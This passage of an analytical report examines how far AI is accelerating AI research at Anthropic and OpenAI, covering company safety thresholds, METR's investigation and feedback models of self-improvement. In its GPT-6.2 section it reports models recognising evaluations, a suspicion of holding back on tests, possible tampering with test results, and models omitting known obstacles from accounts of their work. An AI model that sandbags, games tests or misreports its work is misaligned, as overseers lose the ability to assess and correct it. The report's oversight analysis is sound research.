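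Another approach is to look at finished research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

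The scoring rules probably helped a lot, because an agent with a reliable score can try many ideas and keep what works. People had also fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance for Anthropic's speed tests, in which a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as gains in real training.

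### Who chooses what to work on

Both companies leave the choice of direction to people. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning was a minimal part of what its agents wrote, but that alone proves little, because a plan is short compared with the code that carries it out, so an AI could make every decision and still write little planning. Anthropic described choosing goals as the largest remaining gap between Claude and its researchers, and METR still found people in control there in November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

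Anthropic tested a small part of this judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a wrong next step, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

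Nobody knows in advance which of a researcher's choices will be wrong turns. If those two rates held for every decision, the model would beat the researcher on most decisions only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices were wrong turns. This evidence suggests that Claude was useful as a second opinion but not yet as a replacement, though the judge was also a Claude model.

The crossover depends heavily on whether setting research direction counts as effort. Setting direction is a small part of research when measured in hours. Anthropic imagines people spending most of their time on this "single-digit fraction" while Claude does the rest. If that fraction is 5% and AI does the other 95% instantly, the strict task model gives a 20-fold speed-up and a counterfactual share of 95%, even though people choose everything the AI works on.

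Bostrom weighted effort by its quality, so an hour spent choosing the right experiment could count for more than a week spent running the wrong one. Suppose AI lets a laboratory run ten times as many experiments. One in 10 of the experiments people choose leads to an improvement, but only one in 50 would if the AI chose them. Removing the AI would slow progress by 90%, and removing the people's judgement would slow it by 80%. The AI would be well past the crossover by the counterfactual measure, even though the laboratory also depends heavily on its people. It would not have reached the crossover by Bostrom's stricter condition, which requires the system to contribute more in every significant dimension of improvement, because people are still better at choosing experiments.

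Anthropic argues that judgement matters less than it seems to, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole approach arrive years apart. This is a reasonable description of much recent work, but even routine work requires choosing which fixes to try on scarce chips. As AI makes experiments easier to write, more of them compete for the same compute, so choosing well matters more.

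Researchers disagree about how long people will keep this role. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, before the largest rises in Anthropic's code output. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is validation, because an AI can produce ideas in bulk but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student noted that even experts with decades of experience struggle to do this. A scientist at a leading AI company was more hopeful, saying that models had until recently been unable to rank their own answers, and that once they can, the limit set by human time will "drop out".

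Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have seen the newest systems first-hand, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, and the companies gain from ambitious claims. Some academics described a culture where taking the subject seriously could harm a career. The sample cannot show who is right, because only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and the team found some of them by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion".

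The interviews also combined two questions that the crossover separates: whether AI takes over the research and whether the research speeds up. Participants received a definition of an intelligence explosion in which each AI builds the next one faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people. A participant who expected AI to take over nearly all research, but at a steady or slowing pace, had no separate term for that.

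## Company thresholds for AI-driven research, 2025 to November 2026

AI companies face both of these questions in their safety policies, where they name the abilities that would make their models much more dangerous and set out what they will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic and OpenAI both include the ability to speed up AI research. Neither uses Bostrom's word "crossover", but some of their thresholds are close to that point. How close depends on what the company compares its present pace with.

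### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and rewrote it in February 2026. The February version set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", according to the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Readers asked for clarification, because this could mean that progress becomes twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic said it meant that progress becomes twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, doubling researchers' productivity with compute fixed makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, which is a counterfactual share of 32%.

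Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is full replacement: Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
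- The rate is also double the fastest one that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

Doubling here means making two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A laboratory moving at double that rate would make two ninefold gains in one year, or 81-fold overall.

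The first two conditions use different baselines, and only the comparison with a world without AI help matches the crossover. The table sets the fastest past pace at 1 and shows how the two comparisons can give conflicting results.

| Pace today without AI | Actual pace today | Compared with the past | Compared with no AI | Counterfactual share | Both doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 times | 1.33 times | 25% | No |
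| 1 | 2 | 2 times | 2 times | 50% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 times | 2 times | 50% | No |

In the first row, the laboratory has bought more chips and hired more people, so it would have sped up considerably without AI. Comparing its pace only with its past pace would show a doubling, even though AI supplies only a quarter of the current pace. If progress runs at twice its past rate and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, the counterfactual share is 30%, because the increase is half of the current pace. The share reaches 50% only if AI accounts for the whole increase.

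The last row is the case that led Anthropic to revise the threshold in July. AI has reached the crossover, but ideas have become harder to find or compute is growing more slowly, so AI's help only keeps progress at its earlier pace. Anthropic decided not to count this as reaching the threshold, because whatever is slowing progress might keep cancelling out AI's help. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording therefore requires both the crossover and acceleration. The one exception comes from the word "expects", which allows Anthropic to declare the threshold reached before the doubling has happened, when AI's share may still be below one half.

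Full replacement of research staff corresponds less closely to the crossover. Suppose an AI can do everything the research staff do, but at five times the cost. A laboratory that spent as much on running this AI as on salaries would increase its labour by only a fifth. If human and AI labour add together and nothing else limits research, the AI's counterfactual share is 17%. Anthropic could therefore reach its threshold well before the crossover, much as in Eth and Davidson's case of the expensive AI researcher.

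Reaching the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. If its risk report on such a model left out important information, at least one outside reviewer would have to see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly. Anthropic promises to delay development where necessary if it has a clear lead over every competitor but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes the same promise if all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument and Anthropic has yet to match their precautions. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic promises only to seriously consider a pause.

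Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### Anthropic's verdicts on itself

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach an older, lower threshold for automating the work of entry-level researchers. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. In its February risk report, Anthropic then argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

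METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. It had doubts about the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that the argument left out how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. This omission is more serious, because in several of the economic models progress can start accelerating while people still do much of the work. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

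METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. After Anthropic proposed changes to the report, METR updated its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

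Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to the news site SiliconANGLE, the company said that it had not seen "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", but was less confident of this than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but in the company's view not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. SiliconANGLE's wording compares the current pace with the pace before AI sped up research, while Benzinga's compares it with what the pace would be now without AI. Under the July policy, failing either comparison is enough to stay below the threshold.

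Anthropic's estimates kept rising. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a figure of 1.7 from the later Haiku 5.5 card. If AI caused all the speed-up, and the pace without AI had stayed the same, the counterfactual shares would be 33% and 41%.

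On 5 November, METR published a much deeper investigation, which estimated that Anthropic's pace was nearly double its earlier rate. After comparing her colleagues' report with the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The policy's wording partly supports her, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling to meet the threshold, and a pace that is already nearly double and still rising is a good reason to expect one.

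The comparison with a world without AI is harder to satisfy. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but not all of it, so the pace without AI must have risen too, and the actual pace was less than double that. Cotra's reading therefore holds only if Anthropic expects the acceleration to continue, or if what the company "would expect" without AI has a looser meaning.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a company report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

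A company that writes its own threshold and decides when it has reached it can also change the wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a line but seemed harmless, the laboratory would modify the line or find another way to ignore the event. He also expected laboratories to respond to a model that was obviously dangerous but technically below the line. Anthropic changed this threshold in February, April and July 2026. The July change is reasonable, because help that only offsets a slowdown is not an explosion. But it also means that AI could come to do most of the improvement work at Anthropic without the company having to declare anything.

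### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what they had in 2024. OpenAI chose this level because it may signal that self-improvement is starting to accelerate, which would give the company time to prepare for the higher level.

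The High threshold has no stated speed-up, so converting it to an AI share of progress requires assumptions. If the assistant doubles the amount of research labour, the share is 32%, the same as for doubled productivity. If it only takes over coding, and coding is 40% of a researcher's time, Greenblatt's formula gives 24%. In both cases, a model can reach High while people and purchased chips still account for most of the progress.

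OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research, which either of two signs would indicate. The first is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. Like Anthropic's replacement test, this concerns ability, so it doesn't imply that AI does any particular share of the work. The second is a model that produces a generation of improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace.

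A fivefold speed-up gives a counterfactual share of 1 − 1/5, or 80%. But OpenAI measures the speed-up against its 2024 pace, so this figure is exact only if the company would have kept that pace without AI. If more chips and staff alone had doubled the pace, AI would have multiplied it by a further 2.5, and its share would be 60%. The share falls below one half only if the company could have moved more than 2.5 times as fast as in 2024 without AI. A laboratory with a fivefold speed-up would therefore very probably be past the crossover, whereas a doubling over a past pace is much weaker evidence.

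OpenAI requires stronger security, such as protection against theft of the model, at the High level of self-improvement. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level is too permissive, since OpenAI sets its line at five times the pace and Anthropic sets its own at twice. It also points out that OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement, explained how to compare one release with another, or said how many months "several" means. OpenAI itself judges whether the level has been reached. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator.

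The requirement to wait strengthens the first complaint. If OpenAI kept up five times the 2024 pace for three months before declaring Critical, it would by then have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The criterion of an agent that surpasses human scientists is meant to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI has not said how it would test for such an agent.

The critique proposes halting when a model can complete tasks that would take a skilled person two months, with a 50% success rate. METR already measures task lengths this way, and an independent body could judge the results. This threshold would be easier to check than a generation of improvement if someone built a reliable set of two-month tasks, but it would still measure a model's ability rather than its contribution to research.

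### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had met the High threshold for self-improvement, the first model it had released outside the company to do so. This doesn't show that no internal model got there earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released at the same time, did not meet it. Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 system card describes the five tests that OpenAI used:

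| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, from their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute |
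| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and compete with reference solutions |

Mowshowitz called the gain on NanoGPT a huge jump and noted that some other scores had fallen. He thought the tests were too narrow to give a good picture on their own, but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model.

That experience matters because OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on its researchers, which none of the five tests measures. Each test gives the model a problem with a clear measure of success, as Anthropic did with its Claude agents, so a high score is only weak evidence of how much the model will speed up development of the next one.

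How much a model contributes to research depends on its cost as well as its ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within half a point of Astra on a demanding coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. For work that Sol can do, a laboratory with a fixed budget could do roughly five times as much with Sol as with Astra. Sol could then save more research time than Astra while remaining below the High threshold. The crossover depends on the combined contribution of all a laboratory's models, which tests of a single model cannot measure.

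The scores could also be too low. OpenAI found that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspected, without proof, that Astra had held back on some of the biological tests. He did not make the same claim about the self-improvement tests, but a model that held back on those could reach High before OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI's concerns about Astra apply even if it does less than half of the research. For example, the company says a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, or mislead researchers about an experiment. If nobody noticed, this could weaken the safety measures of later models. A model that did 10% of the work could cause this harm as well as one that did 90%. OpenAI also reported that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work.

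InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Both models had also reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so self-improvement was not the only reason for these measures.

The table below converts each threshold to a counterfactual share, using the April 2025 wording for OpenAI.

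| Threshold | Baseline | Implied counterfactual share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full replacement | Cost of its own research staff | None fixed; 17% in the example at five times the cost | Not reached, judging by METR's November report |
| Anthropic, doubled pace | Expected pace without AI, and fastest past pace | At least 50% once the doubling has happened | Not reached, according to Anthropic in August 2026; reached, according to Cotra in November |
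| OpenAI, High | Researchers' situation in 2024 | None stated; 24% to 32% in the examples | Reached by GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical: fivefold pace | Pace in 2024 | 80% if the pace without AI has not changed since 2024 | OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, below this level |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research agent | Human research scientists | None | OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, below this level |

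## Estimates of AI's effect on the pace of progress, September to November 2026

Anthropic's doubling test depends on how fast the company's research would go without AI, which nobody can observe directly. In November 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic had become and how much of the increase came from AI. Two papers from September had already addressed the separate question of whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next one enough to keep progress accelerating.

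### From better algorithms to better research

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a diagram of arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, which, like a factor share, is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

The most important arrows form a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms. An algorithm is better here if it lets developers train a model to the same ability with less computing power. One simple measure is the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

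Algorithms also affect their own improvement directly, because each idea can make the next one easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this direct elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that algorithms 1% better raise capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability raises the yearly amount of algorithmic improvement by 0.8%. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Progress in algorithms is self-sustaining when

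direct effect + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → research) > 1

The total has to exceed 1 because algorithms that are 1% better need 1% more improvement each year to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If the direct effect is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and growth slows unless laboratories add people or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that 0.8 rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. The earlier rule, that AI's factor share times the returns to research must exceed 1, is the special case in which capability rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency.

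Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. A shortage of chips, data or people with good research judgement could lower an elasticity as AI improves, so an acceleration might start and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues consider even a temporary acceleration notable. They also describe a wider loop in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and data, though Bostrom's definition would count that as outside effort.

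### A gain of 9% where 15% is needed

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback using Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. They calculated that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared.

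If laboratories stopped adding people and chips, and the pace of progress were proportional to research productivity, the 15% would be the productivity gain needed per point to offset each point being harder to reach than the last. Without any help from better AI, the pace would fall to about 25% of its starting level after ten points. With a 9% gain per point, it would fall to about 59%.

On these numbers, AI could pass the crossover while progress was still slowing down. Eight points after it began to help, AI would have doubled the productivity of research, so removing it would halve the pace. The feedback would have been too weak throughout to sustain itself.

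The inputs are weak, and Cunningham and colleagues call the uncertainty in their data and model vast. They most want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Without these figures, the 9% depends on engineers' reports of uplift, which can be far too high and cover only one part of research. If engineers report a fourfold uplift after a rise of 16 points, the gain is 9% per point, but if the true uplift is twofold, the gain is 4.4%.

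Other evidence suggests the 9% figure could soon be too low. Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But they note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in compute, which shortages of power or capital may limit.

They also consider that progress might accelerate only in narrow skills. The loop needs just the abilities that improve algorithms, so AI could improve quickly at AI research while its usefulness in the wider economy, which may depend less on algorithmic efficiency, grew slowly. Narrow progress could also stop the loop. AI might keep getting better at tasks like speeding up the training of a small model, where Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup, while getting little better at finding other kinds of improvement.

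### Fast progress without self-amplification

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences reached a closely related condition independently. His *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a reproduction number, which works like the *k* in Yudkowsky's chain reaction but allows for research getting harder:

*R*<sub>AI</sub> = closure × gain / hardness

Gain is how much a small increase in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Closure is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model after testing, integration and training, and hardness is the counterpart of rising recalcitrance. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the ratio of gain times closure to hardness is above one, and shrink if it is below one. If the 9% is the gain that reaches the next model and the 15% is the hardness,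 the ratio is about 0.6.

More money, chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing *R*<sub>AI</sub>, because they raise the pace of the whole process. A laboratory can therefore double its pace while *R*<sub>AI</sub> stays at 0.6. Conversely, a system with *R*<sub>AI</sub> just above one amplifies its improvements so slowly at first that outsiders may see only ordinary progress. Burtsev argues that researchers cannot tell these cases apart by the slope of a benchmark chart and need to estimate gain and hardness over several development cycles.

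The delay between an improvement and its effect on research also limits how fast those effects can grow. If *R*<sub>AI</sub> is 1.5 and each improvement takes six months to make research better, the effects cannot double faster than about every ten months, however much work the laboratory fits into each cycle. With a three-month delay, the minimum doubling time is about five months. A period of amplification can also end if the good ideas within one approach to AI are used up and nobody finds a new approach.

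Measuring one laboratory may miss feedback that passes through others. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 units of further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other, through published work or shared tools. Measured alone, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.6, which is below one, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1.

The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the forecast acceleration has appeared in real work. His evidence is about task horizons. A task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Naam argues that benchmarks and *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI-driven research, imply very fast growth in horizons, but data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks. From June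 to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied, so the gap widened.

Naam attributes much of the gap to the way benchmarks select tasks. A benchmark needs answers that a machine can grade, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones in daily work. This is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. It is weaker evidence about feedback, because progress could be slower than a steep forecast and still be faster than in earlier years, and four months is a short time to see a change in the trend. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

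### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation provides the missing information about Anthropic, though outsiders can see only part of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR employees, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

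The data covered much more than the data behind earlier estimates. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, it included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also saw how Anthropic attributed progress to particular members of staff. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the most about the subject met often with METR's team and helped with the analysis.

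Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive, and interviews excluded certain topics. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Nearly all the evidence also came from Anthropic's staff, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The assessment is still far more independent than a staff poll or a company's rating of its own models, because METR chose the question and reached its own conclusion.

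### Two years of benchmark progress in one

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

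Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Some of its staff disagreed with one another.

The confidence interval covers only part of that uncertainty. Lorica reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

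The comparison also assumes that the pace of progress in the baseline period was typical. METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. If the normal pace were 20% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

Much of the case for a lasting acceleration comes from models the public had never used. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks these internal models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and the rate was otherwise unchanged, which he writes someone could still argue from the released models alone. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

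But a few strong models at the end of a series can change the slope a lot, and outsiders cannot test these models. METR's result will be easier to judge after Anthropic releases them, or after another year of scores.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration, because compute had not started growing faster. Its tentative best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

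AI's share of the acceleration differs from its share of the work. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI added 0.72, which is 38% of the present pace. Without that 0.72, the pace would be 1.18.

This calculation adds the causes together. If they multiply one another instead, AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.9^0.8, about 1.67, and the other causes have raised it by 1.9^0.2, about 1.14. The share is then 1 − 1/1.67, or 40%. Near METR's central estimate, choosing between the two methods changes the share little, but the share depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. The table keeps AI's part of the acceleration at 80% throughout.

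| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | AI's share if causes add | AI's share if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 7% | 7% |
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 18% | 19% |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers included | 23% | 24% |
| 1.9 | METR's central benchmark estimate | 38% | 40% |
| 3 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 53% | 58% |

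With the additive split, AI reaches the crossover at a speed-up of about 2.7, which is within METR's confidence interval but well above its central estimate. Even if AI explained all of a 1.9-fold speed-up instead of 80% of it, its share would be 0.9/1.9, or 47%, still short of the crossover.

The calculation leaves out help that AI gave before October 2025, so the true share is higher. If AI had supplied a tenth of the earlier pace and still supplied that amount, its total contribution would be 0.82 and its share 43%. For AI to be at the crossover now, it would need to have supplied about 23% of the earlier pace. That seems high as an average for the whole period, since Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code until early 2025, and METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down. But coding agents improved quickly during 2025, so the earlier contribution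 was probably not zero.

Another assumption is that research would have sped up slightly even without AI, to 1.18 times the old pace. If the remaining ideas had become harder to find, the pace without AI might have dropped to 0.9 times the old pace. AI would then account for more than the whole acceleration, and its share of total progress would be 53%. METR did not see strong diminishing returns, which makes a steep slowdown less likely, but a benchmark trend cannot show what would have happened without AI.

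### Why METR discounted a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls on Slack, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Two of its reasons, as reported by Infobae, were that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person does not carry over to the whole company. Someone might write code 12 times as fast but still have to wait for chips or a decision. In May, METR had also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its coarse questions.

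By a rough calculation, the polls are far from the benchmark trend. Under Greenblatt's formula with compute fixed, a twelvefold rise in everyone's labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast. AI's part of the observed acceleration, a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7, requires a labour uplift of only 2.4 to 2.5. That is very close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 from July, which he worked out from lines of code. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, since Kwa works at METR and both comparisons use the same guessed exponents.

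Timing may explain some of the difference. In October, staff described the help they got from the newest model, but the benchmark trend comes from models built mostly with help from older ones. If the newest model is much more useful, the gain should appear in later scores.

The same polls could also change the estimate of feedback. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per ECI point is equivalent to productivity doubling about every five points. If self-reported productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest model, and the newest model scored fewer than five points higher, the gain per point would exceed the threshold. Because METR has a low opinion of the polls, any feedback estimate that uses reported uplift should also be treated with caution.

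In interviews, staff gave METR a clearer account of how AI was speeding up research. They said it mainly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon become more important. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

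This counts against the stricter version of Bostrom's crossover, because people at Anthropic were still making the most important contributions in October 2026. It does not set an upper limit on AI's share, because assistance alone can double the pace if it saves enough time.

### Chips for experiments

METR excluded training compute, but laboratories also need chips to test ideas before they train a full model, so the exclusion does not settle how much of the acceleration came from computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to increase their supply of chips for experiments roughly in proportion. After accounting for those chips, he estimates that AI contributed less than 50% of the acceleration.

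His argument uses Greenblatt's formula, though he says the conclusion does not depend on it. In the formula, doubling both research labour and experimental compute doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling compute supplies the remaining factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. By these exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the joint effect.

If the effect METR attributed to AI is the joint effect, AI's own part of the acceleration is 55% of 80%, or 44%. Its share of the present pace then falls from about 40% to 21% if the causes add, or to 25% if they multiply.

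Whether this correction is right depends partly on what the estimate is for. A history of the acceleration could reasonably give AI some credit for the extra chips, since they might have been a poor purchase without AI to write and run the experiments. But bought chips count as outside effort, and Anthropic would still have them if AI stopped helping. Tadepalli's lower figure is therefore better for locating the crossover, provided that Anthropic expanded its experimental compute as much as his argument assumes.

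Tadepalli also concludes that if chips for experiments caused much of the acceleration, a rule limiting those chips could slow it down. A limit on the size of training runs would not cover those experiments.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in this conclusion. A lack of visible bottlenecks also doesn't determine the reproduction number, since growing outside inputs can sustain unhindered progress for a year.

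### Benchmark progress and general progress

These shares all concern progress on well-specified tasks, because AECI measures only those. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messy tasks, which a program or a language model cannot easily grade. If progress on messy tasks has sped up by a factor of only 1.3, while the pace of benchmark progress has nearly doubled, the 38% share drops to 18%, again assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

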